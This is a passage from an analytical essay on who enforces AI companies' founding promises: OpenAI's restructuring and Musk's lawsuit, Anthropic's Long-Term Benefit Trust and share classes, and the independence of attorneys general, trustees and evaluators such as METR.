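| Company's mission | The Foundation's directors, as well as the company's board and stockholders | 21 days' notice |
| Safety committee's powers | The Foundation's directors | Advance notice of material changes |
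| Ending the memorandum itself | The Foundation | Veto |

OpenAI cannot cancel the memorandum alone, but the memorandum still allows the Foundation's board to give up its Class N stock, and with it control of the company. The attorney general has no veto, but he gets 21 days' notice, which gives him time to go to court and argue that the directors are breaching their duty to the charity. He can also hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense.

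Critics disagreed about how much the states had won. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported complaints that the deal had many gaps. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the original plan, counted 20 concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). It considered the result substantially better than that plan but still contrary to the charity's mission.

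### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk tried to enforce the founding promises in court. He had given OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. He sued in a California court in February 2024, dropped that case, and filed a new one with 26 claims in federal court that August. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring while the case was pending. She also dismissed the claims he had brought on the nonprofit's behalf, because he had no standing to make them.

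In January 2026 Musk was asking for more than $100 billion, which the nonprofit would have had to pay to him. Three weeks before the trial, he changed his mind. Musk (2026), in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, asked for nothing for himself and listed five orders he wanted from the court:

1. Hold OpenAI permanently to safety-first development, open research and broad public benefit.
2. Remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, from the nonprofit's board, and remove him and the company's president, Greg Brockman, as officers of the business.
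3. Make the two men give the charity their equity and other personal gains from the business.
4. Return other improper gains to the charity, including Microsoft's.
5. Undo the restructuring.

The first order would have made a federal judge an outside enforcer indefinitely, because Musk wanted the court to keep supervising product releases and fundraising that touched on the promises. OpenAI (2026) replied that no court could police its business decisions indefinitely and that this job belonged to the attorneys general. It added that under California law, only a director, a sufficient number of members or the attorney general can ask a court to remove a charity's director. Musk was no longer a director, having left the board years before.

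Two claims reached the jury, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed both claims, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to FindLaw. Because Musk sued in August 2024, he could not rely on a breach that he had discovered, or should have discovered, before August 2021 for the first claim or August 2022 for the second. He testified that he had realised the truth only in 2022, when Microsoft was preparing to invest $10 billion.

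The jury never decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. Musk said he would appeal, and Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that Musk's lawyers were also preparing for a possible second phase on competition law. In December 2026 the dismissal still stood, and no court had ruled on the merits of the promises.

Time limits on lawsuits favor a firm that abandons a promise gradually, because a donor who sues after the first small step may have a weak case, and one who waits until the pattern is obvious may be too late. Musk was also poorly suited to defend OpenAI's mission, because he owned a competing AI company and had bid $97.4 billion for OpenAI. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes from the case that it is hard to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties.

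### Did a public enforcer make the difference?

At first sight, OpenAI's promises seem to have held better when a public official could enforce them. The nonprofit still controls the business, and the attorneys general had the power to defend that control. Openness, which depended mostly on OpenAI's own decisions, declined.

The cap complicates this explanation. Profits above it belonged to a charity, so the attorneys general could have fought to keep the cap. They focused instead on whether the nonprofit was getting a fair deal, and California's basis for agreeing not to object was that the terms were financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. As with Blue Cross of California, the state protected the value of the charity's property more than its form.

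Timing also mattered. Neither office is known to have stood in the way when OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019. By 2025 OpenAI needed both of them not to object, or it could have lost as much as $20 billion from SoftBank, so it had a reason to reach an agreement. Now that the deal has closed, an attorney general who wants to enforce the terms may have to sue, which is slower and less certain.

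The Charter does not help to test the explanation, since nobody can show that its trigger has been met. One company and a handful of promises are also too few cases to separate the officials' influence from that of the petitioners, the press and Musk, who were all pressing OpenAI at the same time. The evidence best supports the narrower claim that nonprofit control survived because officials both had a legal right to defend it and had something OpenAI needed.

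### OpenAI's case for the changes

OpenAI maintains that the changes served its mission because it could not develop AGI safely, or influence how others do it, without raising far more money than donors would give. Taylor argues that the Foundation now has a direct path to large resources before AGI arrives, and that these will grow with the company. The Foundation began with a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was by then worth roughly $200 billion, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

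There is a serious argument for removing the cap. Under it, the charity could have waited decades for a payment that never came, whereas it now also gains if the company is only moderately successful. The founders probably did not foresee how expensive computing power would become, so the decision to take outside money looks at least partly like a response to new information.

Dropping the cap is harder to defend in this way. Altman argued in May 2025 that a cap made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not when there were many strong companies. If so, returns above the cap had become less likely, and investors would have lost little by leaving it in place. Yet SoftBank made half its investment conditional on removing the cap. SoftBank may have wanted ordinary shares that it could sell more easily. But the founders had started a nonprofit in the hope of avoiding such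 pressure from investors.

### Could the terms change again?

Some critics think the Foundation has too much power. Fried and Reiter argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that guardians who answer to nobody can hurt both the investors and the mission. Their main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors could override its owner, Unilever, to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 they announced that the brand would stop selling through its Israeli licensee. After a costly fight, Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream there, the opposite of what the directors had wanted.

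Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the OpenAI board's short-lived dismissal of Altman in November 2023, and they think the 2025 restructuring did little to prevent a repeat. They expect future firms to let a large majority of investors remove such guardians.

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, also thinks OpenAI may ask to change the 2025 terms. Investors would have an obvious reason to support this, particularly if the company sells shares to the public. But OpenAI would need the Foundation's directors to agree, and it could not end the memorandum without the consent of California's attorney general.

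Voters elect the attorneys general of both states, and their successors may have different priorities. The memorandum mentions the thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year that OpenAI brings to California. It requires only 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to move either headquarters out of the state. OpenAI could therefore offer to keep those jobs in California in exchange for easier terms, and the Hershey case suggests that an attorney general might consider such an offer.

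## Who can undo Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust?

Anthropic has never been a charity, so no attorney general had charitable property to defend when it reorganised its shares in 2026. Its outside enforcer is a private body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special share that lets it elect a majority of Anthropic's board. Anyone who can change the terms of that share, or the trust's rules, can free the company from the trust's supervision.

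### The design of 2023

Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as a purpose trust with the same purpose as the company. Its five trustees choose their own successors and have no financial stake in Anthropic.

The trustees can elect and remove directors, but they do not run the company. Their power comes from Class T stock, which gives them no share of the profits. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the number of directors they could elect was to grow in stages, from one of the five to two and then three. The last stage was due in November 2024. By 2026 the trust could fill four of the board's seven seats.

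Anthropic regarded the trust as an experiment. It expected the trustees to agree to most changes, but it also added "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power, because by then the company would have more experience with the arrangement and the stakes would be higher.

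This is a sensible way to entrench an untested rule. Flaws in the design would probably show up early, while they were still fairly easy to fix. The strongest temptation to remove the trust would come later, when Anthropic had more to gain. But the failsafe is also an override, a power to remove an outside enforcer or dissolve its powers, and it belongs to the people whom the trust is supposed to restrain. Some of the same people can also sue the trustees for breaking the trust's rules, because Anthropic gave that right to itself and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of its shares for long enough.

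The 2023 announcement did not give the size of the supermajority. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses an AI model to check its entries, puts it at 75 percent of the voting power until November 2025 and 85 percent after that. Each period also had an alternative route that depended on the founders' shares. After November 2025, its requirements included the consent of 75 percent of the founders' voting common stock. The evidence for these figures is thin, and it is unclear whether they describe an override.

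### The case that the trust is powerless

In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman (2024) argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked. Stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and Anthropic had not published the details.

An override can matter even if nobody uses it. If trustees believe that investors would abolish the trust after one unwelcome decision, they may avoid making one. Outsiders who saw no conflict between the trustees and the company could not tell whether the trustees agreed with the company or feared the investors' response.

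Stein-Perlman had also worried that the trust might never get its majority, because Anthropic had not said what would trigger each stage. He dropped this objection when a press report gave dates for the second and third seats, but he still worried about the investors' power.

Anthropic's charter at the time seemed to protect the trust better than Stein-Perlman had feared. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, he concluded that the Class T stock would last until the trust chose to convert it, and that Anthropic could not take away the trust's powers before then. He was surprised enough to call this reading "crazy". He first thought the company could get around the protection by amending a different article, but decided that the charter blocked this too.

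However, the charter governs only the share, while a separate trust agreement governs the trustees. If that agreement lets a supermajority of stockholders replace the trustees, the stockholders can install trustees willing to give up the share, who can then give the consent that the charter requires. Portugal used a similar two-step method when it took collective ownership off its list of unamendable principles.

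loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, reached a similar conclusion about the charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026. It contained no stockholder override. Converting the Class T stock took the trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several other classes. An online commentator who writes under a pseudonym, loops inferred that any way of dismantling the trust against its will must be in the trust agreement. The charter also referred to a voting agreement, which might restrict whom the trust can elect.

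On October 7, 2026, neither agreement was public, so outsiders could not tell whether Longterm Wiki's percentages were the vote stockholders needed to override the trust or only the vote that had to accompany the trust's consent. The difference matters because in the second case the trustees have a veto.

Anthropic replaced the September charter when it went public in November. Its registration statement had 33 exhibits, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). It is unclear whether the 2023 override survived the change and, if so, what vote it now requires. The 75 and 85 percent figures may no longer be current, and confirming either requires checking both the new charter and the trust agreement.

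### Five classes of stock

The new structure is easier to establish. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, sets out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other stockholders | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
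| F | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |

The general vote elects the other three directors and decides most questions that go to stockholders. The founders alone can win it with their single Class F share. Lichtenberg reports that new stock cannot dilute that share. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote the share, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

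The trust's single Class T share is also well protected against dilution. The directors it elects must hold a majority of the board's authorised seats, so Anthropic cannot outnumber them just by adding seats.

The trust can weaken itself by leaving a seat empty. Jay Kreps, whom the trust had elected to the board, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left a board of six, with three directors elected by the trust. Under the September charter, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. In September, while the seat was empty, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking its stockholders to approve the founders' special share.

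These terms largely resolve one version of Stein-Perlman's worry, that big outside investors could vote to get rid of the trust. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Amazon's stake after the offering at 14.6 percent and Google's at 13.4 percent, but both hold nonvoting Class N shares. Even together, the Class A stockholders cannot win a general vote if the founders oppose them. Some investors have other leverage because they also supply computing power and their contracts affect when Anthropic can draw on financing. Zinner notes that having such rights does not show that a supplier has used them to pressure the company.

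### What would the founders need?

The founders are now best placed to undo the trust. They have enough votes to approve a charter amendment in the general vote, but the board would have to propose it, and the trust elects most of the board. An amendment that weakened the Class T share's powers would also need the trust's consent.

A stockholder override would therefore have to be in the trust agreement or in the share's own terms, for example a term that converts the share automatically after a certain vote. It could not be an ordinary amendment.

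Suppose such an override exists and counts votes as a general vote does. To reach a 75 percent threshold, the founders would need to add 24.9 points to their 50.1 percent, which is about half of the 49.9 percent held by Class A. To reach 85 percent, they would need about 70 percent of the Class A votes. They already have some of these, because each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares and Dario Amodei also votes shares that belong to two charities, according to Rijo. The founders could also block the override at either threshold, even if every other stockholder supported it.

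Which votes count toward the override is as important as the percentage required. The result would be very different if the override counted only Class A votes or excluded the founders.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). This could mean one of two things, with different consequences.

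The employees' Class E stock might give them a vote on changing the trust's powers. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the stock as carrying a vote on "specified protections". If those protections include the trust's rights, and the terms let the founders and employees act without the trustees, the two groups could permanently end the trust's control. But the terms could instead require the employees' approval in addition to the trust's consent, which would give the trust an extra safeguard.

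The other possibility is that the founders and employees can sometimes defeat the trust in a fight over one of its four board seats.

### The fourth seat

The trust can freely fill three of its four board seats, but the fourth belongs to a "designated" director. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice for this seat and send the decision to an employee vote. The committee can do the same if the trust tries to remove the designated director without alleging misconduct. Zinner confirms that one of the four seats requires extra approval.

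One seat can decide a vote on a board of seven. Suppose the company wants to release a model. The three directors elected by the founders support the release, and three of the trust's directors oppose it. The designated director sides with the founders' three, so the board approves it four to three. The trustees think she has failed in her job and try to replace her. The committee refuses to approve her removal and the employees vote to keep her, so she stays.

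In this example, the trust keeps its share and all its formal rights, but the founders get their way with the employees' help. The founders don't gain permanent control, because the designated director might vote against them next time.

The veto over a new director is weaker than the veto over removal, at least if the employees can only reject the trust's candidate and not choose their own. Rejecting a candidate would leave the seat empty and could split the board three to three. If the new charter still lets the chief executive break ties, an empty seat would favour the founders.

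Anthropic's president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, sits on the nominating committee, which can obstruct the trust. She can serve because Nasdaq exempts companies that one holder controls from its usual requirement that independent directors handle nominations. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, notes that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board.

This seat could also determine whether the trust survives. Delaware law does not automatically give each class of stock a separate vote on a merger. If Anthropic's charter does not give the trust such a vote, a four-to-three board majority could agree to merge Anthropic into a company that has no Class T stock, and the founders could approve the merger with their own votes. OpenAI's foundation is protected against this because its veto expressly covers mergers.

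The September charter required Anthropic to tell the trust in advance about certain actions, including the transfer of a majority of its shares. This notice gives the trustees time to use their power over directors. An earlier version required only five days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock with at least half the votes. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a threshold of 2 percent, although he did not know how much that would cost the company.

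### Whose side would employees take?

The best-known precedent is discouraging for the trust. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. As Stokel-Walker recounts, investors also applied heavy pressure, Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

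OpenAI's employees had no formal vote, but they won because the company was worth little without them. Many expected to sell shares at a price the dispute had put at risk, though loyalty to Altman and anger at the board's poor explanation probably mattered too. Anthropic's employees may likewise trust founders they work with more than trustees they hardly know.

But employees could also take the trust's side. Some joined Anthropic because of its safety promises and would resent founders who abandoned those promises. The committee cannot control the result of a vote it starts, so the employees' vote is a weak check on the founders as well as a threat to the trust. That check would work best in a dispute where most employees could see the danger themselves and had little money at stake.

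The OpenAI episode also shows that trustees could be forced to back down even if stockholders had no power to override them. The directors who dismissed Altman had the legal power to do so, and no group of stockholders could vote them out, but he returned as CEO within a week. Deleting the override from Anthropic's documents would not protect its trustees from similar pressure. A high, clearly stated threshold for an override might even help them, because they could tell an angry investor to seek the required votes.

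### Ben & Jerry's risk

Fried and Reiter compare the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman to the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, and they see the power to override such guardians as a useful check.

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that the brand's independent directors would choose their own successors and that it could not dismiss them. After their decision about Israel, several American states' pension funds sold Unilever investments. Unilever could not replace the directors, so it overrode their decision by letting the licensee keep selling the ice cream.

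With an override, Unilever's stockholders could have settled the dispute by voting on whether to remove the directors. A high threshold would have protected the directors from being removed over an ordinary disagreement about profits. Elkins and colleagues make a similar case for constitutions that are easier to amend.

Like the Ben & Jerry's directors, Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, but they have less direct power. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), an article in the Swiss magazine Bilanz, reports that the trust can stop company decisions. It can do this only through the directors it elects. Popular AI notes that the registration statement denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. The directors owe duties to the company and its stockholders, and they can disagree with the trustees who chose them. Anthropic's trustees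 would therefore find it harder to do what the Ben & Jerry's directors did, and the case for an override is somewhat weaker.

The current terms also change who would benefit from an override. Fried and Reiter want to protect investors from bad guardians, but if an override depends on the general vote, outside investors cannot use it unless the founders agree. If the trustees made a serious mistake that cost the company $100 billion and made its models no safer, the founders could keep them in place even if every public stockholder wanted them gone. But if the trustees were right and the founders wanted to remove them, the founders would start with more than half the votes.

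Such an override would leave investors exposed to the risk that worries Fried and Reiter, and would give the trust little protection against the people whose promises it is supposed to enforce. Both sides of the dispute should prefer a vote that excludes the founders' special share. Investors could still abolish the trust, so Stein-Perlman's objection would remain, but a high threshold and a delay of perhaps a year would make it harder for them to do so over a single product release.

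### After the founders leave

The Class F share lapses once the company that holds it has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, so at least five would have to leave. The Class A stockholders would then control the whole general vote and elect three directors. The trust would still elect four through its Class T share, which has no expiry date.

Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point. He does not find this very reassuring, because he regards the trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body." Its four current trustees have backgrounds in global health, national security, economics and physics.

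With an override based on the general vote, no single group would start with 50.1 percent, so a supermajority against the trust would be harder to assemble. But investors could reach one without any founder's agreement, which they cannot do now. Amazon and Google could not vote their present Class N shares, but those shares would generally become voting Class A stock if sold to an unaffiliated buyer. If both companies sold all their shares this way, more than a quarter of Anthropic's stock would gain voting rights.

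Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its share. KSL quotes the filing's aim to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", which is hard to reconcile with a permanent trust. If someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the Class T share, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

Once the founders' share lapses, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, with one group up for election each year. If the trust's share no longer existed either, a hostile investor with most of the votes would normally need two annual elections to replace four of the seven directors. That would give employees, customers and governments at least a year to react. The new board could then propose giving up public benefit status, which by default needs approval from only a majority of the voting stock.

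## What keeps outside enforcers independent of the firm?

Anthropic's trustees could hold their special share for decades and never use it against the company. A legal power restrains a firm only if the people who hold it are willing to use it and know when they should. Economists call it capture when an overseer comes to serve the party it oversees. Capture seldom requires a bribe. The firm may instead choose the overseer, pay it, control what information it receives or later employ its members. It may also be able to make any use of the overseer's power ruinously damaging.

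### A supervisor with something to sell

The standard model of an overseer who colludes comes from the French economist Jean Tirole, who published it in 1986. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, the working-paper version, argues that coalitions inside an organisation can greatly reduce both how hard supervisors look and how much they report. The model runs as follows:

1. An owner hires an agent to do a job that is sometimes easy and sometimes hard. The agent knows which, but the owner sees only how much he produces.
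2. When the job is easy, the agent can pretend that it is hard, work less and keep the benefit.
3. The owner hires a supervisor to watch him. Sometimes she finds proof of how hard the job is, and sometimes she finds nothing. She can hide proof but cannot forge it.
4. If she finds proof that the job is easy, the agent will share his gain with her in return for silence. She then tells the owner that she found nothing. The owner cannot catch her out, because honest supervisors often find nothing too.
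5. The owner foresees this and promises the supervisor a reward for proof, at least as large as the most the agent would pay to suppress it.

If silence is worth 10 to the agent, the reward for reporting has to be at least 10. The owner can also make the secret less valuable by giving the agent weaker incentives, but then the agent does less work. Either way, the possibility of collusion reduces the owner's profit, even if the agent never pays a bribe.

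In the AI case, the firm is the agent, the evaluator is the supervisor and the public is the owner. If hiding a failed safety test saves the firm $500 million in delay costs, no public body will pay an evaluator that much for each failed test it reports. But the firm cannot easily pay the evaluator $500 million either. The favours it can legally offer are next year's contract, further access or a job, so the reward for reporting only has to be worth more than those. Limiting these favours is usually cheaper than offering a reward large enough to outweigh them.

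An enforcer and a firm can also collude before the enforcer has found anything to hide. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) extended Tirole's model to a supervisor whom the agent pays to stop monitoring. They found that the owner can ignore this danger if monitoring is cheap and likely to find something, presumably because the supervisor then expects to earn rewards by doing her job. Testing an AI model for rare and well-hidden faults is neither cheap nor likely to succeed on any given day, so an evaluator who wants to please a company may only have to leave part of the model untested.

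### Who appoints the enforcer, and who pays it?

The best evidence on how appointment and pay affect an enforcer's independence comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state requires its more polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the state regulator. Under the original rules, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor known for honesty could expect to lose customers.

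Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. They left about half under the old rules and changed several things together for the rest, which they chose at random. For this group, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants soon after the audit (back-checks). In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

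Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. The back-checks found that 59 percent did. The false readings clustered just under the legal limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. Many auditors worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully when the plant was not their customer, so a shortage of honest or competent auditors does not explain the old system's failures.

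Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution, because the regulator was ready to act on truthful reports. The cut was about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely emissions vary between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, which makes sense because the regulator kept its severe penalties for extreme cases.

The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed, because the plants got most of them together. It also depended on measurements, such as dust per cubic metre, that a second team could repeat with the right instrument. Nobody has an instrument that measures the chance that an AI model will escape its developer's control.

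### Who controls what it knows?

An enforcer whom the firm neither chose nor pays can still fail if the firm controls what information the enforcer gets. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, described this problem in OpenAI's safety procedures as they stood in October 2024. One team tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which decided what to recommend to management and the board. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board. The members rotated every year, and nothing protected them from dismissal. The board could overrule the chief executive, but it relied on people he had picked to keep it informed.

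An earlier OpenAI board had a more basic version of the problem. Helen Toner, one of its members, later said that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

Under Delaware law, a director may inspect any records reasonably related to her position, while a stockholder needs a proper purpose and can usually get only formal documents, such as minutes and board papers. Anthropic's trust is a stockholder, so unless its own agreement gives it more access, its trustees depend on the company and the directors they elect for information. As of October 2026, the trust had no duty to file that agreement publicly, according to loops.

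### What do its members hope to do next?

Members of an oversight body may later want to work for the firm they oversee, which is often the most attractive employer in the field. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests he went easy on the company as a trustee, and his experience presumably suited him to both roles. But the remaining trustees now know that they too could move to a senior job at Anthropic. They may not hold a financial stake in the company while they serve, but that rule does not cover what they may earn afterwards.

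Short terms make trustees less independent. Anthropic has described its trustees as serving one-year terms, so each needs the others' votes every year to stay on. A trustee who regularly annoys the company could lose her seat if her colleagues object.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The directors who dismissed Sam Altman had firm legal authority and, except for one who worked at OpenAI, no stake in its profits. They lost because they could not withstand the consequences of dismissing him.

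On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit removed Altman as chief executive, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that day. Microsoft, which had promised OpenAI about $13 billion, learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

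Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. On Sunday night the board instead hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, to run the company. Within hours Microsoft announced that it would employ Altman and Brockman, and it soon made clear that their colleagues could join them. On Monday nearly the whole staff signed the letter threatening to leave, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back. Of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

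Microsoft's offer was decisive because it made the employees' threat credible in Schelling's sense. Many of them would have hurt themselves by resigning with nowhere to go, but the offer let them leave together and continue the same work. The directors would then have been left running a company with almost no staff, even though nobody had outvoted them.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, argues that AI firms are more exposed to "superstakeholders" than to stockholders. Superstakeholders are employees and suppliers with large stakes in future profits, and AI firms are exposed to them because they depend heavily on scarce talent and on big technology companies' computing power. Founders who want to protect a mission usually try to weaken the stockholders. OpenAI's nonprofit structure kept investors from electing directors but gave it no protection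 against losing its staff and its main supplier in one week.

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and the firm concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors had caused the dismissal, not concerns about safety, so it would be a mistake to treat the episode as a failed attempt to stop a dangerous model. The firm also found that his conduct had not required the directors to remove him. The review has some of the weaknesses this section describes, because the people who commissioned it owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, and OpenAI published only a summary. Stokel-Walker notes that people still dispute what happened. If the finding is right, nobody has yet tested whether staff would defend a chief executive against directors who could show them a frightening test result, since the directors in 2023 showed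 the staff almost nothing.

### The enforcers of 2026

The same weaknesses appear, in different mixtures, among the bodies now expected to hold AI firms to their promises.

| Enforcer | Who chooses its members | Where most of its information comes from | What a hard decision could cost it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trustees | The existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | The company and the directors they elect | The founders' cooperation, and possibly the trust's powers if an override exists |
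| OpenAI Foundation's directors | The existing directors | The company, on whose board many of them sit | Part of the value of the Foundation's own shares |
| Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Voters | OpenAI's notices, and documents they can demand | Jobs, tax revenue and votes |
| Evaluators such as METR | Themselves, but the company decides whether to let them in | The company | Future access |
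| Auditors hired under the White House accord | Probably the company | The company | The contract |

Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, and Anthropic still has a say in choosing new ones. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." He thought the founders' role could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. It could do both, because founders who care about safety will choose trustees who share their outlook, and those trustees will tend to believe the founders when they explain why a promise no longer makes sense.

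The trust does have one useful source of information, the board's safety and risk committee. According to KSL, its two members are Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both of whom the trust elected. As directors, they can demand records that the trustees may not be able to see.

OpenAI chose the opposite balance. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they hear what management hears. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit-law scholar, worries that in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The Foundation also owns a large part of the company, and its charitable work depends on the value of those shares. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, have no endowment to lose if they displease investors. OpenAI has kept two people with safety expertise partly separate from the company's board. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the Foundation's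 board in September 2026, and Zico Kolter both attend the company's board meetings but don't vote.

The attorneys general are the most independent of the five in how they are appointed and paid. They are also the furthest from the technology, and under their 2025 terms they rely heavily on OpenAI to notify them. Their states also have something to lose. Delaware gets a large part of its budget from companies that incorporate there and can reincorporate elsewhere.

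### Evaluators who need an invitation

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, cannot block a release. Its only sanction is to publish its findings, and it needs a company's permission to obtain most of them.

In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developers never intended. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) draws only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," a criticism that an evaluator afraid of losing its access might have softened.

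By then Anthropic had begun to give METR much better access, and in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) it promised a METR team access like an employee's. The team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at the company and interviewed about fifteen people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the access still had limits, including on unreleased models.

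METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Readers could not follow most of the reasoning because Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the material could help other developers speed up.

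That is a good reason, particularly for anyone who thinks AI is already moving too fast, but the same redaction would also hide something embarrassing, and an outsider cannot tell which it did. As a partial remedy, METR had negotiated the right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings relied on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Redactions mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, because nothing the companies withheld was important to the conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The difference may lie in the subject, since details of how a laboratory speeds up its research are especially valuable to competitors.

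Access let METR catch something the public could not have. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

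The factor of 2 mattered for Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the policy's early-warning threshold.

On this record METR does not look captured, since it publicly disagreed with its host twice in three weeks. But nobody can observe the criticisms an evaluator leaves out so that it will be invited back, and METR has few other places to go if a company turns it away. Anthropic's announcement set the standard that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. An organisation that exists to study the most advanced models can meet the financial requirements, but it will find operational independence difficult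 while a handful of companies own all those models.

### The auditors due by December 31

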